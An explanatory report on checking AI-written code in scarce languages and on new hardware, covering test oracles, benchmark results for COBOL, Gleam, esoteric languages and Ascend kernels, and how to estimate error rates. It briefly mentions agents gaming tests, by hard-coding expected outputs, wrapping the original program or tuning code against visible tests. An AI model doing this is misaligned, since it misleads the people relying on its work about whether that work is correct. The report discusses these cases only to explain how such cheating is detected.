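# Checking AI-written code where training data and human experts are both scarce

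## Why these two shortages make AI-written code hard to check

Coding agents are language models that edit files, run programs and revise their code based on the results. They learned to program largely from public code, which is far more plentiful for some languages than for others. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted 21.5 million public GitHub projects for Python in July 2025, 22,200 for Racket, 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit. Racket is a low-resource language, meaning that models have little public code to learn from. Gleam and MoonBit are no-resource languages, so new that training data contains almost none of their code. Training data also contains almost no code in a company's private language, because the company never published it.

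When training data is scarce, an agent's code is more likely to be wrong. This would matter less if someone could check the work, but for much of this code, few people can tell whether it is right. Whoever has to accept or reject it therefore has fewer people than usual to ask.

### Three cases

Suppose a bank has an agent change the way a COBOL program computes interest. COBOL dates from around 1960, and Fortune (2023) reported that banks still depend on it for account transfers, cash machines and payroll, often with poor documentation. The Bank of New York Mellon alone had 343 million lines of COBOL in use in 2012, according to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down*, but very little of the world's COBOL is public. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder*, searched GitHub for it, had a language model repair files that would not compile, and ended with 38.4 million tokens (the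 word fragments that models read). They put the training set of StarCoder2, a general code model, at 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, at least 85,000 times as much. To judge model output, they recruited three professionals, one of whom had between one and three years' experience. The US Government Accountability Office (2025) reports in *Information Technology* that two Treasury systems, 51 and 59 years old, still run on COBOL and assembly language, which a "dwindling number of people" are able to support.

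Both shortages arise when a model writes a kernel for a new accelerator chip. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator. If a model's developers collected its training data before the chip existed, the data contain no code for it. In the chip's first months, almost everyone who has programmed it works for the manufacturer or an early customer. Even established chips get little attention. *InCoder-32B* (2026) lists GPU kernels and hardware description languages, in which engineers write digital circuits, among the areas that code models have largely neglected.

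The last case is a physics simulator whose authors have retired. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which maintains simulation codes for US nuclear security, asked how risky it was to keep relying on Fortran. In *An evaluation of risks associated with relying on Fortran*, Shipman and Randles (2023) judged it "very likely" that within fifteen years the laboratory would be unable to staff Fortran projects with top-rate computer scientists, and put the chance for physicists at about even. They found 1,299 US job advertisements mentioning Fortran, against 128,745 for Python. They thought the language was easier to learn than the laboratory's large application codes, since an experienced programmer can pick up Fortran, but learning one of those codes can take many months or even years. One reviewer of the report objected that staff who could learn Fortran seldom learn it deeply, because they don't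 expect to work on that part of the code for long. Even if the reviewer is right, an agent that wrote flawless Fortran would not solve the problem, because the missing knowledge is mostly about what the simulator is supposed to compute.

### When the shortages come together and when they do not

When a programming language has few users, both public code and reviewers are scarce. Giagnorio and his co-authors faced both shortages when they built tests for Gleam and MoonBit. They had to learn the languages themselves, and the test suites that ChatGPT drafted for them needed major fixes. They also sought a check from the languages' creators and got one for a sample of 50 Gleam tasks. COBOL has the same shortages for different reasons. Its code is plentiful but kept inside institutions, and its once numerous programmers have "largely retired", according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic's COBOL Bet Shakes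 Mainframe Economics*.

A private language with an active in-house team is different because it has experts who can check the code, even if there is no public training data. The carmaker BMW uses one to configure financial products in its regional markets. Chand, Kuntz and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, had no public data for it, so they built 774 training examples and 105 test examples by hand. Checking was easier because senior developers who knew the language reviewed the output. The team could also see whether the model's files were accepted by BMW's existing generator, which turns files in the language into Java and TypeScript.

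Salesforce's AgentScript, a language for defining customer-service chatbots, is likewise missing from public code, so models often make errors when writing it. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks, includes correct programs written by people who knew the language and checks that run each answer through whole conversations. Working without tools, the best of five models produced 38 programs that compiled, and 25 of those passed every check in at least one of three runs. Salesforce can therefore tell the 25 from the other 13, but a firm with the same model and no experts would have no way to tell which of the 38 were wrong.

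### What ordinary oversight relies on

Most software never gets a proof or an audit. Instead, a colleague reviews each change before it goes in, tests run, and users report bugs that both miss. Together these safeguards work well enough that people rarely ask what each one needs in order to work.

A reviewer needs to know both the language and the purpose of the program. One AgentScript setting, which makes the chatbot ask the user for confirmation, reads like ordinary English. It can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the language, even on an action that only looks something up, where it adds a pointless step to every conversation. Whoever writes a test needs to know the right answer. Users can report only the faults they can see. A customer will notice a missing deposit but probably not interest rounded the wrong way by a fraction of a cent, and a physicist looking at a slightly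 wrong simulation sees a plausible result. In the three cases above, reading the code fails first as a check, and testing fails soon after, because the people who would have known the expected answers are missing.

### The oracle problem

The missing piece is what software testers call an oracle, which is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is right: a person, a trusted program, a rule or a measurement. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Inputs are easier to produce, and machines have generated them for decades. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of AI-based approaches, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, it returns "false". To confirm that this is correct,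 the oracle needs the rule that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400, and it must get that rule from somewhere.

Barr and his co-authors make the idea exact. Let $a$ be a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded. The ground truth $G(a)$ is true when that behaviour really is correct; outside trivial cases nobody has access to $G$. A practical oracle $D$ is sound if

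$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a),$$

so that it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if

$$G(a) \Rightarrow D(a),$$

so that it accepts all correct behaviour. In general no oracle is both. "Accept the program if it runs without crashing" is close to complete, because correct programs seldom crash, and a long way from sound. For someone deciding whether to put code into service, unsoundness is usually the worse defect: an incomplete oracle wastes time on false alarms, while an unsound one lets faults through.

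An oracle's knowledge can come from a specification, such as the leap-year rule, which states precisely what a program must do but not how. It can also come from a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour people accept as correct. A bank translating an old COBOL program into Java can use the old program this way, but any fault in it then becomes part of the standard. The simulator is harder to check because it is what the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a non-testable program, one "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Barr and colleagues observe that when no document, program or rule will serve, the final source of oracle information is a human being. Human experts are in short supply here. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr's group collected, only 56 dealt with how to manage when no automatic oracle exists.

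### The four parts of a check

Any check on a program combines a requirement, a way to tell correct results from incorrect ones, a set of inputs, and some degree of independence from whoever wrote the code. The leap-year function is small enough to show how each part can fail while the others are sound.

The requirement may be wrong or incomplete. A function that applies today's leap-year rule perfectly is still wrong for a historian whose documents use the older Julian calendar, in which 1900 was a leap year. Testing the function against today's rule would not reveal the error.

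The oracle, the criterion for judging the code's output, may be weak. If it only requires the function to return "true" or "false" without an error, a function that always returns "true" passes. Better oracles can still mislead. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

The test inputs may miss a fault even when the demand and the oracle are both perfect. Suppose an agent writes a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It gives the right answer for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is also divisible by 400. Testing 1900 or 2100 would expose the fault, but choosing those years takes some knowledge of the rule's exceptions. For an unfamiliar chip or an old simulator, nobody may have that kind of knowledge.

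People most easily overlook the need for tests to be independent of the code they check. If a model writes a function that treats 1900 as a leap year, then writes a test with the same mistake, the test will expect "true" for 1900, get "true" and pass. Testers call errors correlated when two programs or reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Adding more programs does not necessarily fix this. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) took expected answers from one previously accepted program, ran the other accepted programs on the same inputs, and discarded every test on which any of them disagreed. The paper describes the result as a measure of agreement because the accepted programs might share a defect.

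The main substitutes for expert review address different parts of the checking problem. Differential testing compares the code with a program that is already trusted, which serves as the oracle. Running the code in a simulator before the real machine lets a tester try more inputs at less risk. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification, covers every input in its scope but doesn't show that the specification itself is right.

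### How scientists check AI-written code now

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from researchers who program. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a survey run in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided that the output was acceptable. Of these accounts, 506 could be classified, and many mentioned more than one method.

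| How the respondent judged the code | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran it | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
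| Used automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Compared with another AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a check's formality matters less than whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. Running the code, looking at its output and asking the same tool for an explanation all stay inside that exchange. A reference, a known result, a hand calculation or a colleague can provide outside evidence. The rows for these four sources total 99 accounts, so fewer than one account in five reported using any of them, even if no respondent used more than one. This doesn't necessarily mean the others were careless, since someone who asked for thicker lines on a graph can see whether the lines are thicker. But in data handling, a wrongly merged table may look just like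 a correct one, and the fact that the code ran is little evidence that it is correct.

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. This rating was not reliably related to which methods they reported or how many they used (a correlation of 0.05). It correlated more with confidence in the tool (0.33) and confidence in doing the task unaided (0.30). Respondents' confidence may come from trust rather than checking, or their short written answers may be too coarse to show a real link between confidence and methods. The data don't show which. In either case, a developer's assurance that they have checked the code is not very informative unless they explain how they checked it.

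These percentages need care because the respondents chose to take part, 98% of them worked in the United States, and they described from memory a single episode of their own diligence. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may have done more. The researchers also counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a test suite, so at least 2.8% of these episodes involved automated testing. It was more common as a general habit, with 28.7% of the same people saying they used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically, at least about half the time. Seven in ten respondents used Python and more than half used R, neither of which is a scarce language. They were mostly judging code for their own research, and had more information to judge it with than an engineer accepting a kernel for an unfamiliar chip.

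The tools have also changed since the survey, when most respondents used ChatGPT and few used agents that run and repair their own code. An agent can write a test suite in minutes, which would raise the figure for automated testing without adding any evidence from outside the scientist's exchange with the AI. O'Brien and colleagues expect that scientists may spend less effort devising their own checks and more judging whether the agent's checks are the right ones.

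## Estimating how often a model is wrong in a little-used language

The number of faults that get past a check depends on how many reach it. Suppose a bank's tests catch nine in ten incorrect programs and never reject a correct one. If $p$ is the share of a model's programs that are correct, and $c$ is the share of incorrect ones that the tests catch, then the share of accepted programs that are still wrong is

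$$\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

With $c = 0.9$, about 3 in every 1,000 programs the bank accepts are faulty if the model gets 97% of its programs right, and about 41 are faulty if it gets 70% right. Anyone deciding how much checking to pay for therefore needs at least a rough value for $p$.

Many published benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's first attempt passes the tests. For little-used languages, published scores range from zero to nearly 100%, largely because researchers gave the models different tools and tasks of very different sizes.

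### One attempt, no tools

Giagnorio and colleagues compared nine languages on the same 736 tasks, translating a task wherever a language lacked it. The model received a description of one function and its opening line, and had to write the rest. It had no compiler and no second try, though the researchers repeated every task ten times to average out luck. The 227 hardest tasks form a benchmark named McEval-Hard, on which the four models had these pass@1 scores, in per cent:

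| Language | Public GitHub projects | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78 | 89 | 71 | 70 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 65 |
| R | 981,000 | 55 | 80 | 48 | 40 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54 | 84 | 32 | 27 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52 | 73 | 48 | 45 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32 | 52 | 33 | 28 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
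| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The scores were 59–89% for the two high-resource languages, 27–84% for the five low-resource ones and about 0–1% for the two no-resource ones. Among the low-resource languages, the amount of public code predicts scores poorly. Lua has about half as many projects as R, yet models did better in Lua in eleven of twelve comparisons across the study's three benchmarks, perhaps because Lua looks more like Python. In Haskell the score depended mostly on the model, with o3-mini scoring 84% and Qwen 3 scoring 27%. That gap is wider than the gap between Python and Racket for any of the four models. A general claim about how well AI writes Haskell is therefore of little use unless it specifies the model.

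Testing a model on easy tasks can also make it look much better than it would be at a company's real work. On the study's two easier benchmarks, the same models passed between 5% and 20% of tasks in Gleam and MoonBit. One of those tasks was to compute the volume of a cube from its side length, which takes the same line of code in MoonBit as in Java.

Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, meaning that the answer was not a valid program. Syntax errors made up about two thirds of failures for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini on Gleam. In the better-known languages they were typically below 10%, except in Java, where they were around 30%. A compiler reports syntax errors immediately, so a reviewer never has to look for them. In this respect, a model trained on very little code in a language is safer to use than one trained on somewhat more, because its mistakes are easier to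 see.

All four models are old by late-2026 standards. The training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini end in October 2023, five months before Gleam's first stable release. Newer models may have been trained on more code in both languages, and developers now normally let a model compile the code it writes in an unfamiliar language. The scores are best read as a measure of what a model can recall unaided.

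### Teaching a model the language

A company with a private language might try to teach it to a model, and Giagnorio and colleagues tested several ways to do this. The method that needed the fewest resources was putting five examples of similar code into the prompt. This beat supplying passages from the language's documentation slightly more often than not. Neither helped much with hard tasks in Gleam, where GPT-4o went from 1.0% to 1.2% with examples and 2.2% with documentation. The gains were larger in MoonBit, where o3-mini reached about 12% with five examples.

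Further training worked better. The researchers took the base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, which continues text but hasn't learned to follow instructions, and trained it on the Gleam and MoonBit code and documentation they could collect (28.3 and 13.7 million tokens). Its score on McEval-Hard rose to 12.5% in Gleam and 25.9% in MoonBit. To get a usable assistant, they then added back the ability to follow instructions by arithmetic on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

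$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{trained}} + (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the developer's instruction-following version and its base version. Computing it takes no further training and almost no compute. The combined model passed 26.1% of the hard tasks in Gleam and 32.6% in MoonBit, compared with less than 1% for the publicly downloadable version. A model a quarter of the size, treated the same way, passed 22.3% in Gleam and 19.8% in MoonBit.

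This is a large improvement, but it also changes the kinds of errors a reviewer sees. After further training, syntax errors accounted for less than 20% of failures. A rough calculation from the published averages shows the change across all 736 Gleam tasks. Before further training, Qwen 2.5 Coder passed about 6%, and less than a third of its answers had valid syntax but were wrong. After training, and before the weight transfer, it passed about 34%, and more than half of its answers had valid syntax but were wrong. Gleam's compiler would still catch some of these errors, such as a number where the program needs text, but other programs would run and give a wrong result. Unless the company also improved its tests, the better model would leave it with more bad code that looks acceptable.

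### Agents that can run what they write

The estimated error rate changes when the model can test its code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents short tasks in four esoteric languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. A Brainfuck program is a string of single-character commands that move a pointer along a strip of memory and change the numbers there. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

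There were 80 problems for each language, such as sorting a list of integers or finding a greatest common divisor. Models solve nearly all of them in Python, so the difficulty lay in the language. An agent could edit files and run programs on its own inputs as often as it liked. It could then submit up to three answers, learning after each only how many of six hidden tests had passed. A problem counted as solved if one submission passed all six. This is more lenient than pass@1, and closer to how people use agents. The results, in per cent, stand here beside the agents' scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of bug fixes and other changes in popular Python projects:

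| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean of the four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
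| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The best and worst agents are less than 7 points apart on the Python benchmark but 88 points apart in the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scores almost as well as GPT-5.4 in Python but solved only about a ninth as many of the esoteric-language problems. A score on mainstream Python work is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle an uncommon language.

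Running code doesn't help every agent either. Sharma and colleagues tested agents on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, varying the limit on interpreter runs from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose, while Haiku 4.5 scored near zero throughout. Sonnet 4.6 benefited from the extra runs in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck.

How far these scores carry over to COBOL or a bank's private language is debatable. The tasks are tiny, and an agent can quickly get an exact answer from the interpreter. With many private languages, an agent can't run the interpreter freely because the only one is inside a production system. But these languages are usually much easier to write than Brainfuck. I doubt either difference would make Kimi K2.5's score acceptable, but a middling agent could plausibly do much better on a language designed for practical use.

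### When the agent writes a program that writes the program

The best agents owed much of their success to metaprogramming, which here means writing a program in a familiar language that outputs source code in the unfamiliar one. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. The instructions had not suggested this method.

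Metaprogramming helps because it reduces how much the agent has to keep track of. Brainfuck has no named variables, so anyone writing it directly must remember what each memory cell contains and where the pointer is, and inserting a few characters can break everything after them. In Python, the agent can name each cell and write a function that emits the Brainfuck commands for, say, adding two decimal digits. It debugs that function once and reuses it in later problems.

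Sharma and colleagues tested whether the method was responsible for the high scores by forbidding it. Without it, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 instead of 79. The agents did not need Python specifically. They solved 63 and 77 problems with JavaScript as the generating language, and 55 and 79 with Rust. The ban is less informative for Whitespace and Shakespeare, where successful programs are often short or orderly enough to write directly. COBOL and Fortran are more like these two than like Brainfuck in that respect, so an agent has less reason to use a generator for them.

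The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. A written description made almost no difference. With a small library of working Python helpers, which contained no solved problems, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. If this holds for private languages, a company with one expert might do better to have that expert build and check such a library than write a guide for the agent.

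Hardly anyone could follow 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, so reading the generated code is of little use to a reviewer. The generator is ordinary Python, which far more people can read, and anyone who understands the task can follow its overall logic. Checking that the helper functions emit the right target code still takes someone who knows the target language, but they have to examine each helper only once, not every program built from it. However, one faulty helper puts the same fault into every program that uses it.

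A team accepting such code should therefore ask for the generator as well as its output, and keep both. Before accepting a change, someone can rerun the generator and confirm that it produces exactly the submitted file. Otherwise, if someone later repaired the generated file by hand, reviewers would be reading a Python program that no longer matches the code that runs.

### Whole programs in late 2026

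Newer models are being tested on larger tasks. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published on 19 October 2026, introduced two evaluations. The company developed them after hearing from developers and business customers that coding models often struggled with such languages. In the first, MultiLangBench, a model builds a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, a small and very widely used database. OpenAI reported an average pass rate of 87.4% across the languages for GPT-6 Astra (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*).

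This is far harder than completing single functions, and it shows how much the shortage of training data has eased for the best models. But it is a generous estimate for other work. SQLite's behaviour is publicly documented in great detail, and a model will have seen plenty of discussion of it, so training data is scarce only for the language, not for what the program should do. The 87.4% is also a share of tests passed, and a database engine that fails one test in eight, though impressive, is unfit to hold anyone's data.

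The second evaluation is about moving an existing COBOL program to another language without changing its behaviour. The difficulties OpenAI cites include poor documentation, retired programmers, and important business rules that may survive only in the code. More COBOL in the training data would not supply those rules.

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is an outside measurement of similar work. Its first version, now retired, covers 40 programs. Ten are COBOL systems that a model must rewrite in Java. The other 30 are command-line tools in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, each of which the model must rewrite in the other four languages, making 120 migrations. Hidden tests, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line tool, compare the result's behaviour with the original's. A separate checker gives zero to submissions that cheat, for example by wrapping the original program or hard-coding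 the expected outputs.

On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8% of hidden tests passed, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. The models did not have to write code in any scarce language. They had to read COBOL but not write it, so a high score is not evidence that a model can write COBOL.

These averages don't show how rarely a migration was complete. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests on 89 of the 120 command-line migrations and at least 65% on 78, but it did not fully reproduce any program. Claude Fable 5 had a lower average but fully reproduced six. No other model in Vals AI's analysis fully reproduced any, though the analysis does not discuss the two highest scorers. A team that will finish the work by hand might prefer Astra for its broader progress. A team that hopes to accept the code as it stands would care only about complete passes,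 and the better of these two models produced only six in 120.

The COBOL results contain an oddity that a reader of the headline score would miss. Because the overall score gives each of the 40 source programs equal weight, anyone can work back to a model's COBOL score $C$ from its overall score $S$ and its command-line score $L$:

$$S = \tfrac{30}{40}L + \tfrac{10}{40}C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = 4S - 3L.$$

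$C$ is 70%, within rounding, for fourteen of the twenty highest-ranked models, and it is no higher for any of the 79 models. Yet these fourteen differ greatly in strength. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 69.8% of the command-line tests and GPT 5.5 passed 36.9%, so the fourteen are unlikely to be equally good at COBOL. More probably, they all passed the same seven of the ten COBOL programs and scored nothing on the other three. Those three may be very hard, or their tests may be faulty. The replacement version of the benchmark has revised test suites, and until its results are clear, 70% is weak evidence of how well the best models translate COBOL.

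Five of the six agents in the esoteric-language experiment also have scores, under nearly the same names, for rewriting whole programs in widely used languages. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 99.7% of the short problems in esoteric languages but passed 35.0% of the tests when rewriting whole programs. Sonnet 4.6, which was far behind it on the short problems, passed 39.9%. For agents with good tools, the size of the job may now matter more than the rarity of the language.

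### Measuring the rate for one's own work

None of these figures is the $p$ that a bank or laboratory needs, because $p$ depends on the language, the model, the tools and the size of the job, and no public benchmark will match all four. The practical way to estimate it is with a small private benchmark.

The tasks should come from real work, ideally picked at random from last year's completed changes, because people who choose by hand tend to pick tasks that are tidy and easy to test. Completed changes also help when experts are scarce, because if a change has run without trouble for a year, its recorded outputs can supply many of the expected answers. The agent should have what it would have in practice, including the same compiler, documentation and time limit.

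The tasks must also be new to the model. LiveCodeBench, a popular set of programming-contest problems, addresses this by adding new problems and filtering them by release date, but it covers only Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other languages. Tasks drawn from code never shared outside a company are less likely to have this problem, unless the company has trained the model on that code. In that case, it needs a check like that of Giagnorio and colleagues, who removed any training file containing a function with the same name as one in the benchmark, then searched the remaining files for matching runs of eight tokens and inspected the matches by hand.

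The tests that decide the score should stay hidden from the agent. Otherwise it can adjust its code until they pass, and the score is then a poor predictor of how it will do on the next task. Hidden tests can still miss faults, so the share of tasks passed normally overestimates the share done correctly. Recording how each failure happened is also useful, because code that doesn't compile wastes a few minutes, while the failures reviewers will face in practice are in code that the agent tested and declared finished.

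Suppose that the agent passes 18 of 20 tasks. The measured rate is 90%, but another 20 tasks might have given 16 or 20. If the true pass rate is $r$, then the rate $\hat r$ measured on $n$ tasks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. Wilson's method, which Sharma and colleagues also use, keeps every value of $r$ for which the measurement would not be surprising:

$$|\hat r - r| \le z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}},$$

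where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. Solving for $r$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat r = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, this comes to $0.836 \pm 0.137$, or 70% to 97%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, $\hat r \pm z\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$, would give 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the top and too optimistic at the bottom. Other results give these intervals:

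| Tasks passed | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |

A model that fails about one task in six could still get a perfect score on 20 tasks. For a score of 18 out of 20, the ends of the interval are the two values of $p$ in the bank example at the start of this section. If the hidden tests are reliable, the bank should expect between 3 and 41 faulty programs in every 1,000 it accepts. That range is wide, but it may be enough to decide. If 3 would already be too many, the bank needs stronger checks whatever the true rate is, and more measuring would waste money.

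Agents don't give the same answer every time, so each task is worth running several times, but the extra runs don't count as extra tasks. If an agent always passes the same 18 tasks and always fails the other two, five runs each will give 90 passes in 100, for which the table would give an interval of 83–94%. That interval is too narrow, because the bank has still tested only 20 tasks and has learned nothing more about how the agent would do on a new one. A reasonable approach is to average the runs within each task and keep $n = 20$ when working out the interval. Repeated runs also separate tasks that the agent can't do from tasks that it does unreliably, where a second attempt may help.

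Comparing two models requires similar care. Suppose one passes 18 of the 20 tasks and another passes 15. The tasks that both passed or both failed don't show which model is better. If the first model alone passed four and the second alone passed one, only those five tasks count, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. Giagnorio and colleagues compared their training methods with McNemar's test, which uses this principle, but they had thousands of results.

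Running the agent will probably cost less than the experts' time. On Vals AI's large migration tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost about $44 a task and GPT-6.1 Sol about $6.50, and their scores were within three points of each other. Five runs on 20 such tasks would cost around $4,400 with Astra and $650 with Sol. Experts are needed to work out the right answers, so their hours should go into adding tasks, which can be reused whenever a new model arrives.

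## Estimating how often a model is wrong on new hardware and in specialist scientific code

A bank can build a private benchmark from last year's code changes, but a team working with a chip released this spring has no such record. A laboratory still using a simulator after the people who wrote it have gone may have the record, but nobody who knows which changes were right. Both have to rely more on published error rates, measured by people who knew the right answers.

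The headline figure in such a study is often not the most useful one. Since the compiler rejects some of the wrong code, a reviewer needs to know how much of the rest is wrong. If a share $b$ of a model's programs compile and a share $q$ are correct, the share of compiling programs that are still wrong is

$$e = \frac{b-q}{b} = 1-\frac{q}{b}.$$

A model whose programs compile 60% of the time and are correct 50% of the time has an $e$ of 17%. A model with rates of 98% and 70% is better, but its $e$ is 29%.

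### What a kernel programmer has to control

Several research groups have measured how well models write kernels for Ascend, Huawei's family of chips for neural networks. These kernels are written in AscendC, which is built on C++. Programmers have to manage memory movement, alignment and synchronisation largely by hand, as Wen, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *AscendCraft*.

Suppose a kernel for an Ascend chip adds two long lists of numbers. The lists start in the chip's large main memory, but the unit that adds many numbers at once works on data in a small buffer beside it. The programmer cuts the lists into pieces that fit, copies a piece of each into the buffer, adds them and copies the sum back. A simple GPU kernel can leave most of this to the hardware. An Ascend kernel can also avoid the copying by handling numbers one at a time, but it then runs much more slowly. *Beyond Experience*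 (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several kernels that GPT-5.5 had written for one operation, and those that handled numbers one at a time took roughly 27 to 39 times as long as the fastest.

Copies into the buffer also have to line up with 32-byte blocks, each holding eight numbers of the usual four bytes. A list of 1,003 numbers fills 125 blocks and leaves three numbers over, so the programmer has to pad the last block and then ignore the padding. A kernel that handles the padding incorrectly may lose the last three sums or overwrite whatever comes after them in memory. Tests on lists of 1,024 numbers would miss the error because those lists fill their blocks exactly.

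The chip copies data and does arithmetic at the same time, from separate queues of instructions, which helps make it fast. The programmer has to make the arithmetic wait until its data has arrived. Otherwise the kernel may add whatever the buffer held before, and whether this happens can depend on timing. If one part of a kernel waits for a signal that no other part sends, the kernel never finishes.

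A model that knows GPUs well has learned little of this, and there are few public AscendC programs to learn it from. *From Experience to Expertise* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which GPT-5.2 got 92% of a set of simple kernels right in CUDA, the usual language for Nvidia's GPUs, but 14% in AscendC. The tasks were the same, so the model evidently understood the mathematics but usually failed to program the chip correctly.

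### What an intermediate language adds

In AscendCraft, a system from January 2026 by Wen and colleagues, the model first describes the kernel in a small intermediate language that resembles Triton, a popular language for GPU kernels. The intermediate language has separate blocks for copying data in, computing and copying data out, and it hides the details of alignment. Experts wrote examples in it for each category of operator (a single mathematical step in a neural network). The model then translates its description into AscendC in up to four steps: the code that runs on the host computer, the buffer setup, the computation and, where necessary, the padding. After each step, the system compiles the result and gives the model any error messages.

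Of 52 kernels, 51 compiled and 47 of those were correct, so $e$ was about 8%. For models that write AscendC directly, the paper quotes earlier results of below 5% correct for leading models and 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures don't quite agree, but both are far below 90%. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the intermediate language, because AscendCraft also supplied expert examples and compiler messages, and the paper doesn't test these separately.

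The 52 kernels don't include matrix multiplication or convolution, which account for much of the computation in many neural networks. AscendC's interface to the chip's matrix unit doesn't follow the pattern of copying data in, computing and copying results out, so it fits the intermediate language badly. Among the 52, the weakest group was the pooling kernels, which summarise neighbouring values. All six compiled, but two gave wrong answers, which Wen and colleagues attribute to complex control flow and boundary handling.

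### What stored experience adds

Fan and colleagues' method, SAGE, lets an agent learn from its own attempts without any change to the model. After each task the agent stores notes on what failed and what fixed it, and on later tasks it searches those notes. An earlier system gave every retrieved note equal credit when a kernel worked, even if the agent had ignored most of them. SAGE makes the agent record which notes it used before it can test the next version. If the outcome of a task has score $z$, and the agent used the notes in a set $A$, then each retrieved note $m$ receives the credit

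$$\xi_m = \begin{cases} z/|A| & \text{if the agent used it,}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it did not.}\end{cases}$$

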